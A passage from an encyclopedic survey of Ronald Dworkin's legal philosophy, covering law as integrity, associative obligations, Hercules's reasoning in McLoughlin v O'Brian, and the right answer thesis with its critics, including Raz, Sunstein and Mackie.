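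Dworkin can answer that a judge may set aside some past decisions as mistakes, so the judge in the dinner guest's case can depart from the three decisions against guests without waiting for a trespasser to sue. But this makes integrity more flexible, and a judge who can set aside enough decisions may not feel much restraint.

Westmoreland thinks this has already happened in constitutional cases. On Dworkin's approach, the Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel" punishments may prohibit the death penalty, even though the people who wrote it did not think so. Westmoreland argues that a judge with this much freedom will reach the same results as a pragmatist who cares only about justice. This worry is serious for constitutional rights but less so for private law, where Dworkin gave more weight to earlier decisions. In *Law as Weak Integrity*, Hiebaum proposes a version of Dworkin's theory that gives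 morality a smaller role in legal interpretation.

### Compromise and the value of coherence

Legislatures also make more ordinary compromises than laws that treat people differently by birth year. One party may vote for another's environmental law in return for a tax cut, and different agencies may pursue conflicting goals. Marmor argues that much of the resulting incoherence is good. Dividing legislative power helps prevent tyranny, and parties that have to bargain must pay attention to their opponents. He thinks that in a society with many reasonable moral views, fully coherent laws would mean that one group had imposed its views on everyone else.

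Dworkin's principle of integrity condemns laws whose justifications contradict each other, so that the state has to deny in one law what it affirms in another. It still allows some bargains, such as passing both laws that protect forests and laws that create jobs. These may conflict in practice, but one person could reasonably want both. Marmor accepts this distinction, but he thinks that parties with different moral outlooks will often pass contradictory laws too, and that we should not regret this. Many ordinary compromises therefore remain a problem for Dworkin.

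Joseph Raz denied that coherence has any value of its own. In *The Relevance of Coherence* (1992), he credited Dworkin with contributing to legal philosophers' interest in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on Raz's work to explain why coherence may be hard to find in law. Different people make law at different times, with different motives and under different political pressures, so the best justification for one rule may count against another.

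One can also ask why coherence matters beyond what justice already provides. If every court decides justly, courts will treat like cases alike without trying to be consistent. If an early court made a mistake, consistency seems to give later courts a reason to repeat it. Alexander and Kress made this objection to legal principles. Peters adds that the result would then depend on who happened to sue first. If the dinner guest had sued before the three guests who lost, she would not have faced those precedents.

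Dworkin's best reply starts from the fact that people disagree about justice, so a judge can't ensure consistency by telling everyone to do what is just. Waldron develops this into an argument about how political winners should treat losers. Suppose one party gives tenants a right to a hearing before eviction and then loses an election. The winners can repeal the law, but while it remains in force, they should apply the principle behind it to similar cases. They can expect the same treatment for their own laws when they lose power, so each side's past victories become part of a common body of law.

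Marmor also thinks new majorities should respect the laws of the people they defeated, but he takes this as a reason to tolerate incoherence. Respect may require the new majority to keep the eviction law without requiring judges to extend it. Extending it could break a bargain, if the tenants' party won the hearings by agreeing that they would not apply to other kinds of housing. Waldron's argument is most persuasive where the legislature left a question open rather than deliberately setting a limit.

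### Associative obligations

Dworkin also defended integrity by arguing that it makes a government legitimate, meaning that its decisions can create real obligations for citizens. He first rejected other explanations of these obligations. Most citizens never consented to their government, and few can easily leave. A general duty to support just institutions does not explain why a British citizen owes something special to Britain and not to every just country. The argument from fair play holds that people who accept the benefits of a community must share its burdens, but Dworkin did not think a person could incur a debt by receiving something she never requested. He relied on Robert Nozick's example of a philosopher who broadcasts lectures from a truck outside your house and then asks you to pay.

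Dworkin turned instead to families and friendships. We do not choose our siblings, and we rarely decide on a particular day to take on the duties of a friend, yet these relationships create obligations. He called them associative obligations. A group's practices create them only if members can regard their duties as:

- special, because they hold within the group and not toward everyone;
- personal, because members owe them to each other and not only to the group as a whole;
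- the result of a general concern for each member's well-being;
- the result of an equal concern for all members, even if they have different roles.

For Dworkin, citizens can meet these conditions without feeling affection for one another, provided their practices are ones that people with the right sort of concern would adopt. He argued that a community fails this test if its members treat the explicit rules as a truce and owe each other nothing beyond them. Members of a community of principle, by contrast, accept that the reasons for protecting one citizen are also reasons for protecting others. Dworkin concluded that only a state committed to integrity could create associative obligations and so have a sound claim to legitimacy.

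Westmoreland thinks Dworkin dismissed fair play too quickly. People can live decently without philosophy lectures, but not without law, and law works only if most people obey it. Asking citizens to obey is therefore more reasonable than asking neighbors to pay for a lecture. He adds that Dworkin himself used a similar argument in *Taking Rights Seriously*. If fair play is enough to explain why citizens should obey a reasonably just government, Dworkin has not shown that legitimacy depends on integrity.

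The comparison to families also raises a difficulty. Relatives can have open-ended duties because they know each other and share a history. Strangers usually want to know where their duties stop, and Westmoreland fears that treating citizens like relatives would let the state make almost unlimited demands on them. Dworkin could reply that political duties are narrower than family duties, although both depend on equal concern. That reply reduces the danger, but it also makes it less obvious that we can learn much about the state from families.

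The argument also has a logical gap. Waldron describes it as a chain of necessary conditions, in which a state is legitimate only if it has associative obligations, and has those only if it respects integrity. Even if these claims are true, it follows only that a state without integrity is not legitimate. A state with integrity might still lack something else that legitimacy requires.

Waldron thinks the argument is worth repairing and offers his account of winners and losers as a start. He admits the account is incomplete, since the hope of a more respectful community may seem too weak a reason for lawyers' strict attention to precedent. In *Justice in Robes* (2006), Dworkin called his earlier argument "only one way" to connect integrity with legality, and urged readers who found it unsatisfactory not to abandon the general project.

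## How Hercules decides a case

In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin showed how law as integrity works by having Hercules, his imaginary ideal judge, decide a real English lawsuit.

### Mrs. McLoughlin's claim

Mrs. McLoughlin was at home on 19 October 1973 when a car carrying her husband and three of her children collided with a lorry two miles away in Suffolk. Lord Wilberforce recounted what followed in the House of Lords' decision in *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1982). About an hour later, a driver who had been behind the family's car told her that her son might be dying and took her to the hospital. There she learned that her youngest daughter, not yet three, was dead. She heard her son screaming, saw another daughter through a window with a cut and dirty face, and found her husband covered in mud and oil.

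She sued the drivers and owners of two lorries, who admitted that their negligence had caused the accident. The courts assumed, without investigating, that shock had left her with severe depression and a changed personality. English courts already compensated people who suffered "nervous shock" when they saw or heard an accident that injured a spouse or child, and had compensated a father who came upon his injured child moments after the accident. No English court had compensated someone who first saw her family at a hospital.

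The trial judge ruled against her because he thought the defendants could not reasonably have foreseen her shock. The Court of Appeal also ruled against her, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Stephenson thought her shock was foreseeable and the defendants owed her a duty of care, but that policy barred her claim. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dworkin, selections from Law's Empire* lists policy arguments of this kind, such as crowded courts, more expensive liability insurance and fraudulent claims. Lord Justice Griffiths also thought her shock was foreseeable, but held that careless drivers owe a duty only to people on or near the road.

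### Six candidate principles

Hercules considers six principles that might justify the earlier decisions:

- *Physical injury*: people have a right to compensation only for physical injury.
- *At the scene*: people have a right to compensation for emotional injury they suffer at the scene of an accident, but not for emotional injury they suffer later.
- *Lower costs*: people should recover for emotional injury when a practice of compensating people in their position would reduce the overall cost of accidents or make the community richer in the long run.
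- *Direct consequence*: people have a right to compensation for any injury that directly results from carelessness, however unlikely it was.
- *Foreseeable injury*: people have a right to compensation for an injury that results from carelessness, but only if the careless person could reasonably have foreseen it.
- *Foreseeable injury with a limit*: people have that same right, except where it would impose ruinous costs on careless people, out of proportion to their fault.

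Hercules tests each principle by asking whether a judge deliberately enforcing it could have reached the earlier decisions. The physical injury principle fails at once because courts had already compensated parents for shock.

The principle about the scene matches the decisions, but Dworkin thought it did not state a principle of justice, because it gives no general reason why a mother's rights should depend on where she was when the shock came. The principle about lower costs might match them too, but reducing the cost of accidents is a policy, which a government is free to pursue or not, so it does not explain why Mrs. McLoughlin has a right to win. Later in the book, Dworkin rejected the claim that people have a right to whatever rule makes the community richest.

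The other three principles give the same result in every past emotional injury case, so Hercules looks at accident law more generally. Suppose he finds that careless drivers have to pay for physical injuries only if they could have foreseen them. That would rule out the direct consequence principle unless someone can explain why the law should compensate shock more readily than broken bones.

He then has to decide whether to limit liability for foreseeable injury. Dworkin supposed that even a wider search would not rule out either version, so Hercules must choose the one that shows the legal record in a better moral light. He asks which version is more just and which is fairer, in Dworkin's sense that citizens should have some influence over the principles their government enforces. Hercules might think it more just to spare careless people from ruin, but know that almost nobody in his community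 has ever held that view. He could then choose the version without a limit, because he thinks a decent state should not impose a conception of justice that its people reject.

Mrs. McLoughlin wins under that version if the defendants could have foreseen her shock. She would probably also win under the limited version, since her claim would not add a ruinous amount to what the defendants already owed her family. But she lost at trial, where the judge also applied a foreseeability test. A judge who accepts the principle must still decide what a careful lorry driver would expect to happen to the mother of the people he hits.

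### What the Law Lords said

All five Law Lords ruled for Mrs. McLoughlin in May 1982. Lord Wilberforce reasoned step by step. He first asked how a court could let a father recover damages after seeing a car run over his child, but refuse him if he was close by and ran to help. He then asked whether a mother who could recover for what she saw at the roadside should lose because she was a short distance away and came at once.

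This resembles Hercules's reasoning, because Wilberforce asked whether the reason for the earlier awards also applied to the new claim. But he thought the law needed limits because shock can affect so many people. He would restrict claims by the claimant's relationship to the victim, how close she was to the accident in time and space, and whether she saw or heard the event or its immediate aftermath. He counted what Mrs. McLoughlin saw at the hospital as part of the aftermath.

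Lord Scarman came closest to the principle of foreseeable injury. He thought judges should follow principle even if the results were socially unacceptable, and leave Parliament to draw a line in that case. Lord Edmund-Davies thought courts may consider policy, but he found the policy arguments against Mrs. McLoughlin too weak.

Dworkin's Hercules would ask Wilberforce what principle supports his limits. Wilberforce could answer that they protect careless people from liability out of proportion to their fault. But closeness to the accident is a poor measure of whether liability is disproportionate. It would exclude a mother who was the only claimant and reached the hospital a day late, even though her claim would ruin nobody.

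English courts nevertheless adopted Wilberforce's limits. In 1991, the House of Lords rejected claims by relatives of people who died in the crush at a football match, including some who had watched it on television. In *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the UK Supreme Court dismissed, by six votes to one, claims by people who saw a close relative die of an illness that doctors had allegedly failed to diagnose, or who came upon the relative soon after the death. The majority said that people generally cannot recover for the effect on them of another person's death or injury, and that the exception for those who witness an accident or its immediate aftermath does not extend to deaths from untreated disease.

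The majority gave reasons for this line. A driver's carelessness can make a bystander ill from fear for her own safety or for her child's, and it would be arbitrary to compensate one fear and not the other. A doctor's role, by contrast, does not include protecting a patient's family from the sight of the patient's death. Lord Burrows, dissenting, thought the relevant event was the death itself and that allowing the claims would be a principled development of the law. None of Hercules's six candidates depends on what responsibility the careless person had taken on, so his list was incomplete. A line that looks arbitrary may rest on a principle, although the majority's reasons about doctors would not explain why a careless driver should owe less to a mother who arrives a day late.

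### Local priority

Hercules began with cases about emotional injury before turning to other accidents. Dworkin called this local priority. A principle that poorly fits the area of law around a dispute is less acceptable, even if it fits the rest of the law well. If English courts had always refused to compensate shock, Hercules could not ignore this just because the principle of foreseeable injury explained much of the other law.

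Dworkin's reason was that the divisions between areas of law often reflect moral distinctions that people accept. For example, most people think the state needs stronger grounds to punish someone than to make him pay for damage, so a judge should not apply a principle from accident law in criminal law without first asking whether it belongs there. But when a division no longer matches any distinction people find important, Hercules gives it less weight. English judges once held members of most professions liable for careless work but exempted barristers, the lawyers who argue cases in court. Dworkin thought this exemption violated integrity unless some principle could justify it. The House of Lords abolished it in 2000.

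### Mistakes

No attractive principle is likely to fit every past decision, so Hercules has to treat some of them as mistakes, but he cannot do this freely. In *Natural Law Revisited*, Dworkin (1982) described a judge who believes in strong rights for consumers but faces a long, unbroken line of decisions favoring the makers of defective products. She may not treat the whole line as a mistake, because that would make the record look cynical and incoherent.

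For cases between this one and a single stray decision, a judge needs a view about what a principle has to fit, and how closely. Dworkin would accept a weaker fit from a principle that is far better morally. He also asked whether recent decisions should count for more than old ones, and whether a principle must fit the opinions judges wrote as well as the results they reached. The last question matters in *McLoughlin*. In *Hambrook v. Stokes* (1925), the Court of Appeal said that a mother's shock could support a claim if it came from what she saw herself, but not if it came from what bystanders told her. A mother's shock at being told may be just as foreseeable, so a judge who adopts the principle of foreseeable injury has to reject this distinction. If a principle has to fit only results, the judge need not call *Hambrook* a mistake, because the court allowed the claim.

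Dworkin's fullest account of mistakes is in "Hard Cases" (1975), which separates two kinds of force a past decision can have. Its specific authority is its power to settle the matters it directly covers. Its gravitational force is the support it gives to similar claims elsewhere. Suppose Hercules thinks a statute limiting airlines' liability for crashes is a mistake. He cannot repeal it, so he applies the limit to airlines, but he will not use it as an argument for limiting bus companies' liability. If his court has the power to overrule a mistaken judicial decision, that decision may lose both kinds of force. Otherwise, he must follow it on its own facts but need not extend it.

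Hercules also needs a reason for calling a decision a mistake. He can argue that the principle behind it has so little support among lawyers and the public that it would be unlikely to produce another decision like it, or that the principle is unjust. The first argument relies partly on social facts, but the second depends on moral judgment, so two judges who know the same history may disagree about which cases were mistakes.

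### Statutes

When Hercules reads a statute, he treats the legislature as an earlier author in the chain of law. He looks for the reading of the text that best justifies the legislature's decision to enact it, given the rest of the law. Unlike in *McLoughlin*, he can appeal to policy as well as principle, because legislatures may pursue collective goals. He also gives more weight to public opinion, since these goals are for the community to choose.

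Dworkin contrasted Hercules with Hermes, an imaginary judge of similar ability who tries to discover what the legislators intended. Hermes has to decide whose intentions count, how to combine them, and whether to follow what the legislators hoped a statute would do or what they expected it to do. Dworkin thought Hermes could not answer these questions without asking why legislators should have authority over the law. Hercules asks this openly. He treats committee reports as part of the public record that he must justify, rather than as clues to what individual legislators were thinking. He also considers later events, so in the snail darter case he would have to take into account that Congress kept funding the dam after it passed the Endangered Species Act.

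Wellman, in *Dworkin and the Legal Process Tradition*, finds that Dworkin's approach closely resembles that of Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two American scholars whose unfinished 1958 teaching manuscript influenced a generation of lawyers. Hart and Sacks told judges to presume that a legislature consists of reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes, much as Judge Earl imagined consulting an upright lawmaker in *Riggs*. Hercules goes further by making explicit moral judgments about which purposes would best justify the statute.

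### The moral reading and originalism

Some clauses of the United States Constitution are specific, such as the one requiring a president to be at least 35. Others are abstract, such as those forbidding states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws" and banning "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Freedom's Law* (1996), Dworkin argued that judges should read the abstract clauses as statements of moral principle and decide for themselves what those principles require. He called this the moral reading.

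The text and later constitutional practice still constrain a judge who reads the Constitution this way. Dworkin said that even a judge who thinks justice requires equal wealth could not read that requirement into the equal protection clause, because that reading would contradict too much of American law. But she may strike down racial segregation in schools even if many of the people who adopted the clause expected segregation to continue. On Dworkin's view, they enacted a principle of equality, not their own opinions about what it required.

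Originalists believe that the Constitution's meaning was fixed when it was adopted. Dworkin distinguished two versions of this view. Under semantic originalism, judges follow what its authors meant to say, while under expectation originalism they also follow the consequences its authors expected. Dworkin accepted the first and accused Justice Antonin Scalia of slipping into the second. Fortson reports that Scalia replied that he and Dworkin were "in accord: we both follow 'semantic intention.'"

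Scalia and Dworkin disagreed about what the framers had said. Scalia thought the ban on cruel punishments referred to what people considered cruel in 1791. Other parts of the Bill of Rights mention capital crimes, so in his view the ban could not outlaw the death penalty. Dworkin thought the framers had banned punishments that really are cruel, whatever anyone then believed. In his view, the references to capital crimes set out the procedure the state must follow if it uses the death penalty, without settling whether it may use it. This is a plausible reading of the words, but it does not show that judges rather than legislatures should decide what is cruel. Fortson argues that Dworkin's theory is a modified form of originalism, tied to legal principles. This captures Dworkin's concern with what the text says, but his principles also have to fit later decisions that the framers could not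 have known about.

### Real judges and Sunstein's alternative

Dworkin acknowledged that no real judge has time to compare every candidate principle with the whole of the law. He said that Hercules shows the structure of an argument that real judges make only in part, and he called their efforts a partial justification. A judge hearing Mrs. McLoughlin's case might study only the decisions about shock and road accidents, but she should be ready to look further if someone shows that her principle conflicts with another part of the law.

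This is a good answer to the claim that Hercules is useless as a guide, but it does not show that a partial search will usually reach his result. Hercules rejected the direct consequence principle only after he had looked beyond the cases about emotional injury, and a judge who stopped earlier might have adopted it. Even if she does her best, she cannot tell whether the next area of law would have changed her mind.

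Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks judges should not try to imitate Hercules even in part. In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995) and *Legal Reasoning and Political Conflict* (1996), he argued that people can often agree on a result, and on a modest principle to support it, without agreeing on anything deeper. They may all want to protect an endangered species, for example, though some care about the animals themselves and others about their usefulness to people. Judges have little time and no special training in philosophy, and they sit with colleagues whose moral views differ from theirs. Sunstein therefore recommended that they reason by analogy from earlier cases and avoid large theories where possible. This also shows respect for the losing side, because the court does not have to reject that side's deepest convictions.

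Dworkin replied in an essay he later included in *Justice in Robes* (2006) that an analogy needs a theory to support it. Mrs. McLoughlin resembles a mother who saw the accident, but she also resembles one who heard about it by telephone, and a judge cannot decide which resemblance matters without some principle. Sunstein accepted that analogies need principles, but wanted judges to keep those principles as narrow as they could. Dworkin also let judges start with narrow principles rather than grand theories, but thought they should move to more general ones when a challenge forces them to, which he called justificatory ascent.

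They still differed about what a judge should do when such a challenge arises. Dworkin thought she must answer it, because otherwise she may be using the state's power against someone without a good reason. Sunstein accepted that deeper theory is sometimes necessary, but he thought a judge often has good reason to leave the question open. *McLoughlin* gives both of them some support. Five judges agreed that Mrs. McLoughlin should win while disagreeing about limits and the place of policy, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein valued. But because they had not agreed on why, their decision gave little guidance to the families who had watched the football disaster on television.

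## The right answer thesis

A mother who reached the hospital a day late would lose under Lord Wilberforce's limits but might win under the principle of foreseeable injury. Dworkin thought that at most one of these answers could be correct in law. His right answer thesis is that nearly every hard case in a developed legal system has one legally correct outcome, even if nobody can prove which.

According to the thesis, a case can have a right answer even if lawyers never agree on it and a hard-working judge fails to find it. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) compared a hard case to the question whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower. Historians may never settle that question, but he either murdered them or he didn't. It is harder to say whether hard cases are like this, because Richard's guilt depends on what he did in the fifteenth century, while a legal right, on Dworkin's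 theory, depends partly on moral principles.

### Principle and policy

Dworkin's account of what judges do requires right answers. "Hard Cases" (1975) defends the rights thesis, which Karlsson's *The Legal Philosophy of Ronald Dworkin* (1977) summarizes as the claim that judges characteristically do, and should, enforce the parties' existing rights, even in hard cases. If neither party has a right to win, there is no such right for the judge to enforce.

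The rights thesis requires judges to rely on principle, not policy. A judge argues from principle when trying to show that a decision respects someone's right, and from policy when trying to show that it advances a collective goal, such as a stronger economy. Dworkin argued that in a democracy, elected legislators should choose which goals to pursue and who bears the burden. He also argued that imposing a new duty after the fact is unfair, an objection he also made to judicial discretion. These objections are weaker when a court enforces a right, because a right does not depend on how many people want it enforced, and if the claimant already had one, the defendant already had a duty. Hercules may still appeal to policy when he reads a statute, because he is working out what rights the legislature created.

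Dworkin's example was *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972), a Court of Appeal case. In June 1969, contractors digging up a road in Birmingham carelessly cut the cable that supplied a steel factory, which lost power for 14 hours. The metal in the furnace lost £368 in value, and the factory lost the £400 profit it would have made on it. The factory lost another £1,767 because it could not process four more batches before the power came back. The contractors accepted that they owed the £368 and hardly disputed the £400, but refused to pay the £1,767.

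Dworkin thought the court could approach this claim in two ways. It could ask whether a firm in the factory's position had a right to compensation for lost profits, or whether awarding it would be an economically wise way to distribute the cost of such accidents. Lord Denning openly relied on policy. He pointed out that electricity boards were not liable for such losses, and that most people put up with power cuts and try to catch up on their work the next day. He also feared endless claims, some of them false and nearly impossible to check, and thought it better to spread many small losses across the community than to put them all on one contractor. The court reduced the damages to £768. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented and would have awarded the £1,767 because it was a direct and foreseeable result of the contractors' carelessness. He refused to let Denning's policy arguments determine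 the legal principle.

*Spartan Steel* is therefore an awkward example for the claim that judges characteristically decide on principle. Dworkin could reply that some apparent arguments of policy are really about rights. Denning's worry about putting the whole loss on one contractor resembles the principle, which Hercules considered, that careless people should not face ruinous costs out of proportion to their fault. But the difficulty of checking claims looks like a concern about the cost of running the courts. Lawyers could call it a contractor's right not to face claims he cannot test, but if they can redescribe every policy in this way, the distinction between principle and policy no longer restricts judges. The rights thesis is more convincing as a view about how the court should have decided, because whether the contractors owed the factory £1,767 does not seem to depend on whether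 other people work harder after a power cut.

### Tom's contract

*No Right Answer?* began as an essay in a 1977 volume honoring Hart. Dworkin imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided about whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious, and few of the legislators had thought about the question.

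Lawyers normally assume that a contract is either valid or not valid. A judge has a duty to enforce a valid contract, at least if nothing else stands in the way, and a duty to refuse to enforce one that is not valid. Someone who thinks Tom's case has no right answer has to reject this assumption, and Dworkin distinguished two ways of doing so.

One argument against the right answer thesis is that there is a third category between valid and invalid contracts, just as there are middle-aged people between the young and the old. Dworkin agreed that a legal system could create such a category. It might make contracts valid if both parties are over 21, invalid if either is under 16, and "inchoate" if the younger party is between those ages, leaving the judge free to decide whether to enforce an inchoate contract. But lawyers have no word for such contracts, and they treat "not valid" as the denial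 of "valid". A judge may also have no duty either way, but it does not follow that there is a third category. A tennis umpire might be free to decide whether to call a fault, but the ball would still have landed either in the service court or outside it.

The other way is to accept that there is no third category but claim that the contract falls into neither of the two. This requires separating two statements that lawyers usually treat as equivalent:

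- It is not true that Tom's contract is valid.
- It is true that Tom's contract is not valid.

If Tom is on the border of middle age, it may be wrong to say that he is middle-aged and also wrong to say that he isn't. Similarly, someone may hold that it is neither true that a contract is valid nor true that it is not valid. On this view, the judge has no duty to enforce the contract and no duty to refuse. Dworkin considered three arguments that the law has such gaps, based on vagueness, positivism and the lack of proof.

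### Vague words

Dworkin argued that the vagueness of "sacrilegious" does not make the law about Sunday contracts indeterminate, because the words of a statute do not fix its legal effect by themselves. Judges also need a view about how to interpret vague words. They could, for example, assume that a vague statute changes the law only where it indisputably applies. Since people dispute whether a Sunday contract is sacrilegious, Tom's contract would be valid. On the same approach, Hart's rule against vehicles in the park would not apply to the toy car.

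Someone might object that it is also unclear where the undisputed meaning ends. Dworkin answered that, according to his opponent, the statement "this contract is sacrilegious" is always true, false or neither. Unless it is true, the judge must treat the contract as not sacrilegious. Every contract therefore has a right answer, although a judge may be unsure which category a particular contract belongs to. The reply works against an opponent who believes in exactly three categories. A philosopher who thinks the boundaries between the categories are also vague can still find some contracts without a right answer, though probably fewer.

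Dworkin used this cautious approach only to show that vague language does not have to make the law indeterminate. He did not recommend it, and Hercules does not read statutes this way.

In one of four essays on Dworkin in the *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (Griffin, Brink and colleagues, 2015), David Brink makes a related point about disagreement. Suppose an old statute regulates "toxic" substances, and scientists have since changed their minds about which substances are toxic. The statute applies to the substances that really are toxic, whatever its drafters believed. People can therefore disagree about how to apply a word even when its correct application is determinate. Brink recognizes that this does not prove that nearly every case has a right answer. The point also helps less with "sacrilegious" than with "toxic", because chemistry will not settle whether Tom's contract is sacrilegious.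 If anything settles that, it will be an argument about the statute's purpose and what would justify the statute.

### When lawmakers have decided nothing

Positivism seems to create gaps more directly. If law depends on what people in authority have done, the law may not settle Tom's case, because lawmakers may have neither commanded courts to enforce contracts like his nor commanded them not to.

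Dworkin argued that most forms of positivism do not have this consequence. Suppose a contract is valid when lawmakers have commanded courts to enforce contracts like it, and otherwise not. If they have given no such command, Tom's contract is not valid, and he loses. A positivist can say that a contract is not valid only if there is a separate command to that effect, but then she must deny that "not valid" is the negation of "valid".

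To keep the gap, she needs a practice in which lawyers may call a statement of law true if lawmakers acted in one way and false if they acted in another, but may not call it either if they did nothing. Dworkin illustrates this with scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, and may deny only what contradicts it. Dickens never wrote whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth, so the scholars can neither assert nor deny that he did. Under looser rules, they may assert whatever best explains what David did and said in the book, so the question about Steerforth may have an answer.

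Tom's case probably has no answer if lawyers argue by the strict rules, but almost certainly has one under the looser ones. Dworkin concluded that whether such a case has an answer depends on the practice of the particular legal system, and that a general theory of law cannot settle it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) treats his logical argument as only a preliminary step toward the right answer thesis, and objects that he tries to constrain positivism by limiting what counts as the negation of a proposition of law.

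In "Legal Reasons, Sources, and Gaps" (1979), Raz gave positivists another account of where the gaps are. He accepted that there is no gap where the law does not address a matter, because the law permits what it does not prohibit, but he found gaps where legal sources are vague or conflict. Tom's case therefore depends again on whether moral reasoning about a vague statute can establish what the law already is, and Dworkin and the positivists disagree about that.

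### The lack of proof

Dworkin thought that most people who deny right answers are persuaded by another argument. They argue that reasonable lawyers can know everything about the statute, the legislators and public opinion and still disagree about Tom's contract, and that neither side can be right because neither can prove its case.

The argument assumes what Dworkin called the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a statement cannot be true unless someone could demonstrate it once all the "hard facts" were known. Hard facts are physical facts and facts about what people do and think. To demonstrate a statement is to support it so well that anyone who understands it would be irrational not to accept it. One reason to believe the thesis is the view that only hard facts can make a statement true. But reasonable philosophers disagree about that view, so the demonstrability thesis seems to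 be untrue by its own standard.

Dworkin thought the scholars' game also counted against it. The scholars can have good reasons to think that an affair with Steerforth explains David's later conduct better than its absence would. No experiment could confirm this, since nobody has had exactly David's history, but they can still tell better arguments from worse ones. Dworkin conceded that law is more difficult, because lawyers have to ask what justifies past decisions as well as what explains them. A skeptic can therefore accept that some readings of a novel are better than others and still doubt that some moral justifications are better than others.

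### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

Suppose a judge has studied Tom's case for a month and cannot decide. She may conclude that she doesn't know whether the contract is valid. Concluding that it is neither valid nor invalid is different, and she would have to show that the arguments on both sides are equally strong or cannot be compared. Other lawyers could dispute her reasons, just as they could dispute an argument that Tom should win.

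Dworkin therefore treated "there is no right answer" as one more legal claim, not as the default when other arguments fail. He accepted that such a claim can be correct. If the scholars ask whether David had type A blood, they should refuse to answer, because nothing in his history makes one blood type more likely than another. He thought no one could find such cases in law by searching the law reports, because each opinion argues that one side has the better case, and lawyers would dispute any example.

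Dworkin bears the same burden. A judge who is uncertain about Tom's contract has no more reason to assume that there is an answer than that there isn't. To meet it, Dworkin argues that ties should be rare. In a legal system with few settled rules, two theories might fit the law equally well. In one with as many statutes and decisions as the United States or Great Britain, an exact tie is unlikely, and if there is one, the judge can ask which theory is morally better.

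### Skepticism from outside morality

This argument fails if no moral theory is better than another. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) responded to philosophers who agree that slavery is wrong but deny that it is objectively wrong. He called them external or archimedean skeptics, because they claim to judge morality from outside it, without using moral premises or disturbing ordinary moral opinions. Internal skeptics reject some moral claims because they accept others. For example, someone may deny that any sexual act is wrong in itself, because she thinks that only suffering is bad.

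Dworkin denied that external skepticism leaves ordinary opinions undisturbed. In a dispute about abortion after a diagnosis of serious fetal abnormality, one person might think the abortion is forbidden, another that it is required, and a third that it is permitted but not required. A fourth might think all of them are mistaken because moral judgments cannot be true or false. Dworkin pointed out that the fourth view has the same practical consequence as the third, since under it nobody has a moral ground for demanding or opposing the abortion. He also argued that when someone calls abortion wrong and adds that this is true whatever anyone feels about it, she is making a further moral claim, so a skeptic who denies that claim is taking part in the moral argument.

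Stephen Guest, in the collection by Griffin and colleagues, defends the right answer thesis by appealing to David Hume's distinction between facts and values. Hume held that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts alone. If so, facts about the universe or human psychology cannot establish that an action is permitted. But a skeptic may instead argue that nothing has the property of being wrong, just as we can conclude that nobody is a witch without relying on any premise from witchcraft. Dworkin saw that this argument would not be morally neutral, but a skeptic can still make it without claiming neutrality.

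John Mackie, an Australian philosopher, held a view of this kind and applied it to Dworkin in "The Third Theory of Law" (1977). He argued that moral judgments have a subjective element that no argument can remove. If the law depends on what is morally best, and not on what people conventionally think best, then statements about the law are subjective too. Dworkin could answer that a judge who believes the factory deserves its £1,767 cannot also believe that the opposite view is just as good. That is true, but a colleague who disagrees with her can say the same, so the result still depends on which judge hears the case.

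Leiter takes up Mackie's worry in his work on objectivity, and thinks moral claims should meet the same standards as scientific ones. Dworkin had considered a similar objection in 1978. He imagined a machine that could predict scholars' opinions about David Copperfield from their blood chemistry, but could not predict astronomers' opinions about the number of Jupiter's moons. This would suggest that the astronomers were responding to something outside themselves and the scholars were not. Dworkin replied that the scholars would still have the reasons their training had taught them to recognize, and would not need to stop debating the novel. This is a good defense of continuing the debate, but if two scholars had followed that training perfectly and still disagreed because of their blood chemistry, it would be hard to see what made one of them right.

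### Ties and incommensurable values

One can reject skepticism and still think that many hard cases have no single right answer. Finnis, who compared looking for the right answer to looking for the novel that is both shortest and most romantic, thought that a hard case may have several acceptable answers and many that are plainly wrong.

Raz's account of incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) makes this more precise. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A sign of this is that one option can improve slightly without becoming better than the other. In the dinner guest's case, suppose a judge cannot choose between the customers principle, which fits more decisions, and the expected visitors principle, which is morally more attractive. She then finds another old decision that fits only the customers principle. This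 would put that principle ahead if the two had been exactly tied, so if she still cannot say that it is better, they may never have been tied.

This weakens Dworkin's argument that ties are rare in a developed legal system. A large body of law makes it unlikely that two theories will fit equally well, but it does not determine how much extra fit would make up for less moral merit. Dworkin recognized the difficulty in 1978. He thought a utilitarian who compares actions by the pleasure they produce could make sense of a tie, though it would be unlikely. If instead the best moral theory requires government to treat people with equal respect, it is hard to say what a tie between two conceptions of respect would be. He concluded that a hard case without a right answer would have to involve some "more problematic" kind of indeterminacy or incommensurability. He did not think anyone had shown that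 such cases were common, but admitted he had not ruled out that someone could.

Dworkin could also reply that the judge may be uncertain. Perhaps the expected visitors principle was better all along, and one more decision was not enough to change that or to make her notice it. The test alone cannot distinguish such uncertainty from incommensurability, but it gives Dworkin's opponents a positive argument, which he asked them for.

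Lewis Kornhauser's "No Best Answer?" (1998) questions the assumption that there must be a best interpretation. There might be none, for example, if a judge can rank three principles on each of three considerations but cannot measure how much better one is than another, a problem familiar from voting theory.

| Consideration | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with past results | A | B | C |
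| Fit with past judges' reasons | B | C | A |
| Moral merit | C | A | B |

Principle A is better than B on two of the three considerations, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. If the judge prefers whichever principle does better on more considerations, every principle loses to another. Dworkin would tell her to make one overall judgment instead of counting, the same answer he gave when critics asked how to combine fit and justification. That would avoid the cycle, but only if she can tell how much each consideration matters relative to the others.

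### If many cases have no right answer

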